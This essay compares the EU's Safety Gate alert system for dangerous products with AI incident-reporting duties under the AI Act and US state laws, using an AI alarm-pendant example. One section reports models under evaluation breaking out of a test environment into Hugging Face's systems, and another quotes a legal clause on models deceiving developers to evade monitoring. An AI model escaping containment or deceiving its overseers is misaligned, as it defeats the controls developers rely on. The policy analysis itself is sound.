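# What Europe's alert system for dangerous products teaches about reporting AI incidents and recalling AI models

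## How Europe's alert system for dangerous products works

Safety Gate, formerly called RAPEX, is the European Union's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. If an authority in one country finds a toy that could choke a child, for example, it has the toy taken off the shelves and records the toy and the action taken in a shared database. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks the entry and passes it on to authorities in the other countries, who look for the same toy in their own shops. Thirty countries take part, including all EU members and the other countries in the European Economic Area.

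Governments now want a similar way to learn when an AI model has caused harm and to correct the model or stop its use. Safety Gate has done this for products such as hair dryers and perfumes for more than twenty years, so there are figures on how well such a system performs.

### From 139 alerts to 4,671

The system goes back to the General Product Safety Directive of 2001, which required products to be safe even where no special law covered them. The European Commission's *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024* (2025) reports that exchanges between authorities began informally in 2001 and became mandatory in 2002. The Commission's news article *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026) puts the launch in 2003. The difference matters little because the yearly counts begin in 2003, with 139 alerts.

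A directive works only through the national laws that each member state writes to carry it out. In May 2023 the EU replaced this one with a regulation, which applies directly and in the same words everywhere. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since 13 December 2024. The Commission justified the change largely by saying that people had moved their shopping online and that new kinds of product had brought new risks. The Regulation kept the alert system and added duties for online marketplaces, firmer rules on recalls and a channel for consumers' own reports. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would also update the rules on market surveillance (the checking of products already on sale), and in March 2026 it still planned to do so later that year, in a European Product Act.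 According to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026), a draft law from September 2026 included liability for marketplaces, a surveillance fee and centralised enforcement.

For the ten years up to 2022, the annual number of alerts stayed between about 2,000 and 2,500. It then rose to 3,412 in 2023, 4,137 in 2024 and 4,671 in 2025. The European Commission credits stronger enforcement, which is probably right, but much of the increase comes from BMHCA, a synthetic fragrance that can harm the reproductive system and that the EU has banned since March 2022. In 2025 cosmetics made up 36% of all alerts, and the Commission found that BMHCA was behind almost eight in ten of those, or more than a quarter of the year's total. An inspector can often find it by reading the list of ingredients. The totals are therefore a fair measure of how much the authorities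 use the system, but they don't reliably show how dangerous the products on sale in Europe are.

### The path of an alert

One of those perfumes is Swettie Femme, an eau de parfum from the United States by the brand BB NY, sold in 100 ml bottles. Italy's alert about it, SR/04398/25, appeared in the weekly overview of 19 December 2025.

Every alert starts with a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale and can order measures against them. Authorities find dangerous products through their own inspection programmes and EU-funded joint testing. They also stop some at the border and follow up on consumer complaints and company reports.

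The authority then has to decide how dangerous the product is. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which contains the operating rules for Safety Gate, sets out the method. An official writes down a harm scenario, a short chain of events that leads from the defect to the injury, then gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a baby's soother has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking during its lifetime, a baby then has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the fragment into its mouth, and then a 1 in 10 chance of choking on it. The scenario has a probability of 1 in 2,000. The official also grades the injury from 1 (first aid is enough) to 4 (possibly fatal), and uses a grid to find the level of risk for that probability and grade. At 1 in 2,000, the risk is serious for a grade 4 injury, high for grade 3, medium for grade 2 and low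 for grade 1.

A product that contains a chemical banned under EU law counts as a serious risk without any individual assessment. The perfume met this rule because its list of ingredients included BMHCA, which is banned.

The next step is a measure against the product, and without one there is normally no alert. The system includes both measures ordered by an authority and those a company takes voluntarily. The Italian authority ordered a distributor to stop marketing the perfume. According to the same weekly overview, Finland turned back a finger paint at the border, and an online marketplace removed its listing for a folding hair dryer that could give the user an electric shock. Even a serious accident does not appear among the alerts if it leads to no measure. If the danger is urgent, authorities may also notify a measure that they are still planning.

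Each country has a single contact point, an office that checks its authorities' notifications for completeness and submits them. A notification describes the product (brand, model, barcode, batch number, photographs) and what the authority knows of the supply chain. Under the current rules, the country has four working days after the measure to submit it. The perfume's entry is hard to reconcile with that deadline because it dates the ban to 12 September 2023, more than two years before publication. Two other perfumes that Italy notified have the same date in the same overview. The entries include no explanation. Italy may have been clearing a backlog, or someone may have copied a date from one form to the next.

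The Commission also has four working days to check that the notification is complete and falls under the rules. Officials may move it to another category or send it back with questions, in which case the four days begin only once they have the answers. The rules don't require them to test the product, and the Commission accepts no liability for the accuracy of what a country has sent in. Once officials validate the notification, it goes to all the other countries. The letters SR in the perfume's number stand for serious risk, and alerts about lesser risks carry the letters OR. By mid-December 2025, the SR numbers had passed 4,400 and the OR numbers had passed 160, so alerts about lesser risks are a small share of the total.

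The other countries then search their own markets. They presume that the first authority was right about the danger, though they may investigate and reach a different view. They report what they found or did in follow-up notifications, of which there were 5,794 in 2025. The overview of 19 December listed no other country that had found the Italian perfume. It also included a baby soother that the United Kingdom had notified on behalf of Northern Ireland because it contained too much bisphenol A (a chemical that disrupts hormones). Germany, Estonia and Slovenia had also found the soother and taken measures. Some national bodies also pass alerts on to the trade. In *Cosmetic Safety Gate alerts impacting the Irish market* (2026), Ireland's regulator of health products, the HPRA, lists the cosmetics from December's alerts that are relevant to Ireland and tells distributors that they must not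 supply them.

After validation, the Commission publishes a summary of the alert without waiting for these searches. The summary describes the product, the risk and the measure taken, and the Commission later adds the other countries that have found the product. New summaries appear daily, especially on Fridays, according to *Safety Gate*, a guide from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA). Summaries move to an archive after ten years.

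### The parts of the system, and what it leaves out

The name Safety Gate covers several tools. The Rapid Alert System is a network that only national authorities and the Commission can access. The Safety Gate Portal is the public website, where anyone can search summaries of the alerts for free.

Companies report through a third tool, the Safety Business Gateway. They must use it when they learn that a product they have sold is dangerous or that a defect in it has caused an accident. Companies could choose whether to use an earlier version under the old directive, but the new Regulation made the tool compulsory. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which set the guidelines for RAPEX under the old directive, required authorities to make their own risk assessment and did not bind them to the company's.

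The Consumer Safety Gateway is the newest of the four. Anyone can use it, in any official EU language, to report an accident or a product that seems unsafe. The report goes to the relevant national authority, which investigates and decides what to do. An authority can turn a company's report into a draft alert without re-entering the information. Companies and consumers cannot issue alerts themselves, so a report leads to an alert only if an authority has the time and the will to act on it.

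The Commission has added some smaller tools to these four. A web crawler looks for products that are still on sale online after an alert, and online marketplaces have to register a contact through whom authorities can get a listing removed quickly. More than 1,200 marketplaces had registered by the end of 2025. In a 2026 check of 35 marketplaces, 91% had registered and named their contact, up from 53% a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026).

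The system does not cover food, animal feed, medicines or medical devices, which have their own alert systems. The Regulation also excludes living plants and animals, animal by-products, pesticides for plants, certain aircraft and antiques, and vehicles that a transport company operates for its passengers. The system covers most other consumer products, including private cars, and many products for professional use. Perfumes and toys each have their own safety law, and the general rules apply to them only in part. Alerts about them reach Safety Gate through a separate 2019 EU law on market surveillance.

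### Withdrawal and recall

A withdrawal stops the supply of a product that has not yet reached its users, while a recall takes back products that users already have. The distributor of the baby soother did both on 19 September 2025, so shops stopped selling it and parents were to return theirs. The Italian perfume was subject only to a marketing ban, and as far as the entry shows, buyers kept the bottles they already had.

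The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation defines a recall only in terms of returning the product, but the remedies it provides are broader. The company must normally offer consumers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. Where it is easy and safe, consumers may repair the product themselves, for instance by installing a software update, or throw it away and still claim a refund. In practice, then, a recall is any effort to get back, repair or disable a product that is already in use. Recalls are much harder than withdrawals, because a withdrawal needs the cooperation of only the few companies that hold the stock, whereas a recall works only if a great many people hear of it and act.

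### AI models and the comparison with products

A provider is the company that develops an AI model or system and places it on the market, roughly equivalent to a product's manufacturer. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank that screens loan applications with one. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can change it or switch it off for everybody at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run a copy on their own machine, where the provider can't change it or switch it off. A copy that someone has modified, for example by compressing it or training it further, is a derivative model, and it may well circulate under another name.

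The comparison between AI models and products is plausible because both often turn out to be harmful only after release. Whoever first notices the harm is in one country or company, while people in many others use the same model and can't act until they know which one to look for. A provider that takes a hosted model offline does something like a withdrawal, and downloaded copies raise the same difficulty as products already in people's homes. A few of the Regulation's provisions could also apply to AI. Authorities that judge a product's safety must consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where the nature of the product calls for it, and the Regulation covers products that a company gives away in the course of business as well as those it sells. After finding one dangerous product, authorities may also ask the manufacturer about others with the same components, which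 is close to what a regulator would want to know about derivative models. But these provisions were written for consumer goods, and the definition of a product, "any item", does not mention software. The comparison looks weakest when authorities have to assess the risk. The Italian authority could call the perfume a serious risk because its ingredients list included a banned chemical, whereas the harm a model does depends heavily on what people ask of it and what they connect it to.

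## Deciding what must be reported, and how fast

The Italian authority banned the perfume on the evidence of its ingredient list, without needing an injured customer. Safety Gate generally works this way. An inspector or a laboratory finds a danger, and the alert is based on the harm the product could do. Laws on AI incidents mostly require a company to report only after its system has killed or injured somebody or done some other listed harm. Such a rule is easier to apply than one based on risk, because nobody has to judge which risks are large enough to matter. But the information arrives later, and always too late for the first victim.

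### Who must report a dangerous product

The General Product Safety Regulation requires a manufacturer to act immediately if the information it holds gives it reason to believe that a product it has put on the market is dangerous. It must correct the problem, warn consumers and notify the authorities in the countries where the product is on sale. The threshold for reporting is low because any product that is not safe counts as dangerous. A safe product presents no risk in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, or only the minimum risk that goes with using it. Importers and distributors have similar duties.

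A separate duty covers accidents. If a product has caused a death or seriously harmed someone's health, permanently or temporarily, the manufacturer must notify the authority of the country where the accident happened. Illnesses count as well as injuries. An importer or shop that hears of such an accident must tell the manufacturer.

Manufacturers must report a dangerous product "immediately" and an accident "without undue delay" from the moment they know of it, but the Regulation sets no fixed number of days for either report. Authorities have four working days to submit an alert, counted only from when someone takes a measure against the product. Laboratory tests and letters to the manufacturer can take months before that without anyone missing a deadline.

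Authorities must send an alert when a risk is serious, meaning that it calls for rapid intervention. This includes risks whose effects are not immediate, so a fragrance that may damage fertility years later can qualify.

### How severity and probability make a serious risk

The Commission's Delegated Regulation of 2024 replaced the RAPEX guidelines of 2019 and contains much the same method for telling a serious risk from a lesser one.

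As with the baby's soother, an official combines the grade of the injury with its probability over the product's lifetime. Grade 2 may need a visit to an emergency department, but the person recovers within about six months. Grade 3 normally means a stay in hospital and effects that last longer or never go away. Grade 4 includes severe permanent disability and harm to reproduction as well as injuries that could kill. This is the full grid:

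| Probability of the injury | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
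| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than that | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose a company sells an alarm pendant for elderly people. The wearer presses a button and speaks, and an AI system decides whether to call an ambulance. The company licenses the language model behind the system from a large AI developer. During a routine test, an engineer finds that the system often mistakes slurred speech, a common sign of a stroke, for drunkenness and does not call an ambulance. Several thousand people already wear the pendant, but nobody who needed an ambulance has yet gone without one.

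The worst plausible chain of events has four steps. The wearer has a stroke during the life of the pendant (1 in 20) and can still press the button but slurs their words (1 in 2). The system dismisses the call (1 in 4), and the delay kills the wearer or leaves them severely disabled (1 in 5). Multiplying these probabilities gives 1 in 800. On the grid, a grade 4 injury with that probability is a serious risk.

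The figures are guesses, so the official also has to check whether different figures would change the result. A grade 4 injury remains a serious risk down to a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the estimate could be twelve times too high without changing the result. The official should also try other scenarios. For example, a wearer whose medication slurs their speech might fall, spend the night on a cold floor and need treatment, but recover within weeks. At a probability of 1 in 400, that grade 2 injury is only a high risk. The pendant's overall risk level is the highest that any scenario reaches, so it remains serious.

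This method can identify a danger before anyone is hurt, but it depends on knowing what the product is for. An official can look up how often elderly people have strokes, and the engineer can measure how often the system dismisses a call. Nobody could do the same for the licensed language model by itself, because other companies may use it for tutoring or writing software, and each use would need its own chain of events. The calculation also covers only one pendant and its owner, so the result is the same whether the company has sold a hundred pendants or a million. This is a weakness for AI models, because a single fault can reach every user on the same day.

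### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or help run the electricity supply, and those that serve as safety parts in certain regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as lawmakers changed it in July 2026. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

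- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list includes only events that have already happened. *AI Act incident notification* points out that this is odd in a law that otherwise regulates AI by risk. The item on fundamental rights covers more than physical damage. If a recruitment system unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, that is a serious incident even though nobody is injured. But the provider has to recognise that the rejections were unlawful before reporting it.

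Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must do so as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that it probably did. There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

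- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms or is likely to harm people in several countries
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for everything else

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum fine for not reporting at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

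Under the 2026 changes, some of these reports go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It normally receives reports about a system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. For some providers, the reporting duty under Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. These are providers of listed high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, and providers of AI in medical devices.

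The Act also required the Commission to publish guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). No final version appears to have followed by December 2026, so the draft is only an indication to providers of the Commission's thinking. The first aim listed in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is to create "an early warning system" that alerts authorities to harmful patterns. But the duty to report begins only after harm has occurred, so the warning can be early only for people the system would otherwise have harmed later.

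### When Article 73 begins to apply

Published accounts disagree about when Article 73, which covers incident reporting, begins to apply. In its account of the provisional deal on the 2026 changes, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers intended to delay. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* records that Article 73 began to apply to AI in certain regulated products on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date.

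The final text of the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, supports the August date because it postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general date. For AI in regulated products, it now applies earlier than first planned, because the original Act set August 2027 for those systems and their "corresponding obligations", and the new wording omits that phrase.

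But Article 73 probably binds almost nobody yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Later copies of the same model share the exemption. A company that launches a recruitment tool in October 2027 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to report a serious incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Few mandatory reports are likely before 2028, and a low number in the first years should not be taken as evidence that the systems are safe.

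### General-purpose models

A separate duty already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this class. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of these models to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

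The Act does not specify how long "undue delay" is, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025 sets deadlines for providers that choose to sign it. They must send a first report within 2 days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within 10 days for a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. They must then send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

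The five-day category has no direct counterpart in Article 73. It includes the theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control, and it is the closest European AI reporting comes to requiring a report before anyone is hurt. The category had a test of sorts in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

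### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition, which covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
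- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

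New York's RAISE Act at first had its own definition, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the legislature amended it to adopt California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with the same definition.

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied each element of the clause to the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that the state laws arguably did not cover the incident. The models had evaded restrictions, but it was debatable whether they had deceived anybody, and harder still to show that the episode had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't establish deception or increased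 risk without an investigation, which is what a report is meant to start. I find no good answer to this in the statutes.

### The pendant under each rule

The fault in the alarm pendant is a good test of these rules because it is clearly dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose the pendant goes on sale in January 2028 and the engineer finds the fault in March, so that the postponed parts of the AI Act apply. The Act lists deciding which calls for help are emergencies as a high-risk use.

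| Rule | What triggers a report | Time limit | Does it catch the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product law, dangerous product | Reason to believe the product is dangerous | Immediately | Yes |
| Product law, accident | A death or serious effect on health | Without undue delay | No |
| Safety Gate alert | A measure against a serious risk | 4 working days after the measure | Yes, once there is a measure |
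| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider becomes aware that a high-risk system presents a risk | Immediately | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the code | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
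| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |

Under EU product law, the engineer's test result is enough to require the company to tell the authorities at once. Because the pendant contains a radio, the duty would in practice come from the EU's law on radio equipment rather than the general Regulation, but the two have similar rules.

Article 20 of the AI Act gets much less attention than Article 73, but it is the Act's closest equivalent to the manufacturer's duty in product law. A provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Lawmakers postponed Article 20 but not Article 73. If the company had launched the pendant in 2026, Article 20 would not have applied to it unless the company later changed the design significantly.

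None of these rules requires the developer of the language model to report the fault, even if the pendant company tells the developer about it. Other customers may have built similar products on the same model, and they would learn of the problem only if the developer chose to warn them.

If a wearer then dies because the pendant did not call an ambulance, the pendant company has to report the accident under European product law and also under Article 73, which gives it at most 10 days. The model's developer also has 10 days to report under the code, if it has signed the code and its model counts as one with systemic risk. The American laws still require no report, because a single death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe and this one involved neither stolen weights nor a loss of control.

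### Near misses and the cost of too many reports

A common proposal is to extend AI reporting to near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while no widely adopted system does so for AI. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies must report only mass deaths or enormous damage, a government will learn little beyond what is already in the news. The case for including near misses is strong, because officials who can study only the failures that caused harm have fewer to learn from and find out about them later.

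But a near-miss rule might not have caught the pendant, because an engineer found the fault in a test, not after a wearer had a stroke and almost went without an ambulance. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event", and a test result fits that definition poorly. Product law avoids this problem by requiring a report when there is reason to believe a product is dangerous, whether or not anything has happened. That seems a better approach for AI than a longer list of reportable events.

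Counting faults rather than events would also keep the number of reports down. If a model handles 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of every million, a rule that counted events would produce 100 near-miss reports a day from one fault, and officials would spend their time sorting duplicates. A rule that counted faults would produce one report, with an estimate of how often the fault occurs. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem in the field. They also describe the burden that large volumes of automated alerts already place on the staff who check them.

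Safety Gate is some evidence that authorities can handle thousands of warnings a year about dangers that have not necessarily injured anyone. It also shows that problems that are easy to find can make up a large share of alerts, since one banned fragrance accounted for more than a quarter of them in 2025. Two features help limit the number of alerts. A company's report goes to an authority and does not automatically become an alert, and alerts are mandatory only when the risk is serious. An AI scheme could copy both features, accepting many short reports but passing on few.

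Setting the threshold for reporting is harder. Every general-purpose model has known weaknesses, and determined users keep finding ways round its safeguards. If developers had to report any reason to suspect danger, they would either report constantly or decide for themselves what was worth mentioning. The product grid cannot set the threshold, because there are no reliable probabilities to put into it. A scheme for AI could rely more on severity, and require developers to report any newly found fault that could plausibly kill someone or let someone take control of a critical system, even if nobody can say how likely that is. This would produce some false alarms, but they would be a small burden if the first report were only a short notice.

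Arnold and Llerena propose several ways to keep the reporting burden low. Companies could send a simple notice while they deal with the problem and a full account afterwards. They could cover less urgent events in periodic reports, with the details anonymised or combined. Arnold and Llerena would apply the narrow definitions in today's state laws only to the more demanding disclosures.

They also warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for that assessment, the company can avoid reporting by assessing risks less carefully. Product law has the same weakness, because a manufacturer judges danger from the information it already holds. The General Product Safety Regulation partly makes up for this by requiring manufacturers to investigate complaints and keep a register of them. For AI, a duty to report faults would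 need a matching duty to test for them. Without one, the pendant company would have been in a better legal position if it had never run the test.

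## Who reports dangerous products, and what goes unreported

Only authorities can issue alerts, so the number of alerts depends on how thoroughly the authorities of thirty countries search, what they search for, and whether they report what they find. These practices differ so much between countries that nobody can tell from the alerts how dangerous the products in a country's shops are.

The fullest evidence comes from an evaluation of the old directive, which the Commission ordered from the consultancy Civic Consulting. Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues (2021), in *Study to support the preparation of an evaluation*, analysed 25,850 published alerts from 2005 to 2019, interviewed 60 people from authorities, companies and other bodies, and received 153 responses to four surveys. They also used an earlier study that included interviews with 137 officials across all the participating countries.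 The work ended in December 2020, so it does not cover the new Regulation or the record years since 2023. Much of the data came from the authorities, some of which did not know how many product safety staff they had or how many inspections they had made.

### Where alerts come from

Most authorities plan their inspections and tests once a year, based on earlier findings, consumer complaints and the products that appear most often in Safety Gate. Alerts therefore tend to lead to more alerts of the same kind: once several countries have reported a product, authorities in other countries give it higher priority. The joint tests that the Commission pays for covered seven products in 2024, including high chairs, slime toys and disposable e-cigarettes.

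No published figure appears to exist for the share of alerts that begin with an inspection. The Commission's factsheet *Safety Gate 2024* (2025) breaks the year's alerts down by country, product and risk, but not by who first noticed the danger. Older figures exist for customs authorities, which took 11% of the compulsory measures in 2012 and 13% in 2013, according to the news site EUbusiness. These percentages exclude companies' voluntary measures, so the customs share of all alerts was probably lower.

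There is only indirect evidence of how often companies report dangerous products. Motor vehicles made up 9% of alerts in 2024, and most of those probably began with the manufacturer. Alleweldt and colleagues found that vehicle alerts often gave the number of cars recalled worldwide, which an inspector in one country would be unlikely to know. It is unknown how many alerts about toys or chargers start with a company's report.

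The same is true of consumers. BEUC's *EU must step up its efforts* (2026), a press release from the European federation of consumer organisations, notes that people do not always know how to report an unsafe product. Companies and consumers now each have an official online reporting tool, so the Commission could publish the number of alerts that result.

### Why Italy sent 1,193 alerts and Greece none

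Italy sent about 26% of all alerts in 2025, according to Iraola Iribarren's *Record number of dangerous products intercepted by the EU in 2025*. The table shows her figures for five countries, along with each country's population in 2018 and the product it reported most often in 2024.

| Country | Alerts in 2025 | Alerts per million people | Most common product in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1,193 | 20 | Cosmetics (94% of its alerts) |
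| Germany | 465 | 6 | Motor vehicles (50%) |
| France | 455 | 7 | Toys (39%) |
| Romania | 2 | 0.1 | Cosmetics (53%) |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | Jewellery (75%) |

Greece's low figure doesn't mean its shops are the safest in Europe. Goods move freely within the EU, and people in Athens and Milan can buy much the same toys, chargers and perfumes, often from the same websites. Differences in danger are even less likely to explain the last column. Almost all of Italy's alerts concerned cosmetics, and according to the same factsheet every one of Portugal's concerned a motor vehicle. Toys made up 15% of all alerts that year, so Portuguese shops almost certainly sold some dangerous ones too, and probably nobody in Portugal reported them.

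The numbers also change faster than the range of goods on sale in a country does. Romania sent two alerts in 2025, but the percentages in the factsheet work out only if it sent at least fifty the year before. Hungary, with fewer than ten million people, sent 291 alerts in 2014, which was 12% of the total and more than any other country, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU Publishes 2014 RAPEX Report*. Inspections can change that quickly, since an authority can start or end a campaign within a year.

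So the gaps mostly reflect what authorities do, though staff numbers alone don't explain them. Romania told Alleweldt and colleagues that it had 510 full-time market surveillance staff, more than any other country that gave a figure, and carried out 29,539 inspections in a year. Its inspectors checked 15,245 products in 2018 and found 41 dangerous ones, or 0.3%. German authorities tested 27,541 products that year and counted 12,715 as dangerous, or 46%. The median across countries was 4%. The comparison is rough because countries define "dangerous" differently and the German figures include products for professional use, but differences in the goods could not plausibly explain such a large gap. Inspectors who pick suspicious products and send them to a laboratory will find far more dangerous ones than inspectors who glance along the shelves, and inspection counts don't distinguish between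 the two.

### What a rising total means

The European Commission attributed the record number of alerts in 2025 to the "growing effectiveness of the system", and Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, added that authorities were detecting dangerous products more quickly. The number of alerts cannot support his claim about speed, because it does not measure how long detection took.

BEUC rightly warned in a press release that the statistics do not show whether products have become less safe, or whether authorities have checked more of them or become better at checking. Yet the same press release begins by citing the total as proof that the EU must overhaul its rules. Stieffatre's *2025, a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU* presents the Commission's explanation alongside another, that Europeans are importing more goods from platforms known for breaking EU law. The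 explanations could both be true, and the total does not show which matters more.

The alerts on BMHCA, a fragrance ingredient, show how a new ban can raise the total. Perfumes containing it had been legal until the ban took effect in March 2022, when they began to count as a serious risk. They were no more harmful than before, and inspectors needed only to read the label to identify them. Taking these perfumes off the market does protect people, but the number of alerts depends largely on how many brands used the ingredient and how many labels inspectors read. The alerts will fall once the old stock has gone, even if enforcement has not weakened.

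Alerts on clothing followed a similar pattern, reaching about 630 a year in 2010 and 2012 and falling to fewer than 200 by 2019. Countries ran several joint campaigns on children's clothes and fancy dress between 2008 and 2014, and Alleweldt and colleagues think these may explain the earlier peak.

The fragrance BMHCA cannot explain the latest increase of 534 alerts, because the Commission's percentages imply that alerts on it fell from about 1,400 in 2024 to about 1,300 in 2025. Over the same year, alerts on toys rose from roughly 620 to 750 and those on electrical appliances from roughly 410 to 510. Alerts on cosmetics with other problems also rose, partly because the EU banned another chemical, TPO, in 2025, which led to the first alerts on nail polish containing it. The other increases could reflect more dangerous goods, more checks or both.

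A falling total is just as ambiguous. Serious-risk alerts on consumer products other than vehicles fell from 1,926 in 2014 to about 1,500 in 2019. Alleweldt and colleagues mentioned this fall alongside other signs that safety was stable or improving, but cautioned that inspection priorities also affect the count. Five years later, the Commission presented a rise as a success. The total can't be used to detect a problem if a fall can be read as safer products and a rise as better enforcement.

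An alert also doesn't show the scale of a problem unless it includes the number of units affected. BEUC complains that only authorities can see this number. The Commission gave Alleweldt and colleagues an extract covering twelve months from May 2019, with 536 alerts that each affected more than 1,000 items and together covered 41.8 million. An alert covering 1,008 units of a gadget and another covering 4.5 million units of a construction product each count as one in the annual total.

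### Why dangerous products go unreported

Authorities have very little money for testing. Alleweldt and colleagues estimated that EU countries spend about €122 million a year on staff who check products without a safety law of their own, such as furniture and clothing. All other costs, including laboratory tests, came to at most 0.34% of that, which is about €415,000 for the whole EU, or roughly €15,000 per country. Cyprus's consumer protection service, which is also responsible for toys, had about €5,000 for sampling and testing.

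This probably helps explain why the fragrance accounts for so many of the alerts. Reading a label costs almost nothing, while finding a banned plasticiser in a doll or a fault in a charger takes a laboratory. An authority with €5,000 will mostly find problems it can see without testing, so the alerts probably miss undeclared chemicals more often than those on the label.

Laboratories are scarce even in rich countries. Some German states have no public laboratory of their own, so a suspicious product may have to wait for a test. Germany also divides market surveillance among about 70 authorities, and one official told the researchers that each handles too few cases to develop a routine.

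The authorities are also short of staff. The median country had about 12 full-time staff per million people for all consumer products, and Sweden reported fewer than one. The median country carried out 407 inspections a year per million people, in a market with millions of different products. In Euronews (2025), BEUC's director Agustín Reyna asked for more money, equipment and staff for the authorities, and stronger powers against online marketplaces. The market surveillance fee that Euronews found in the draft law of September 2026 could provide some of the money.

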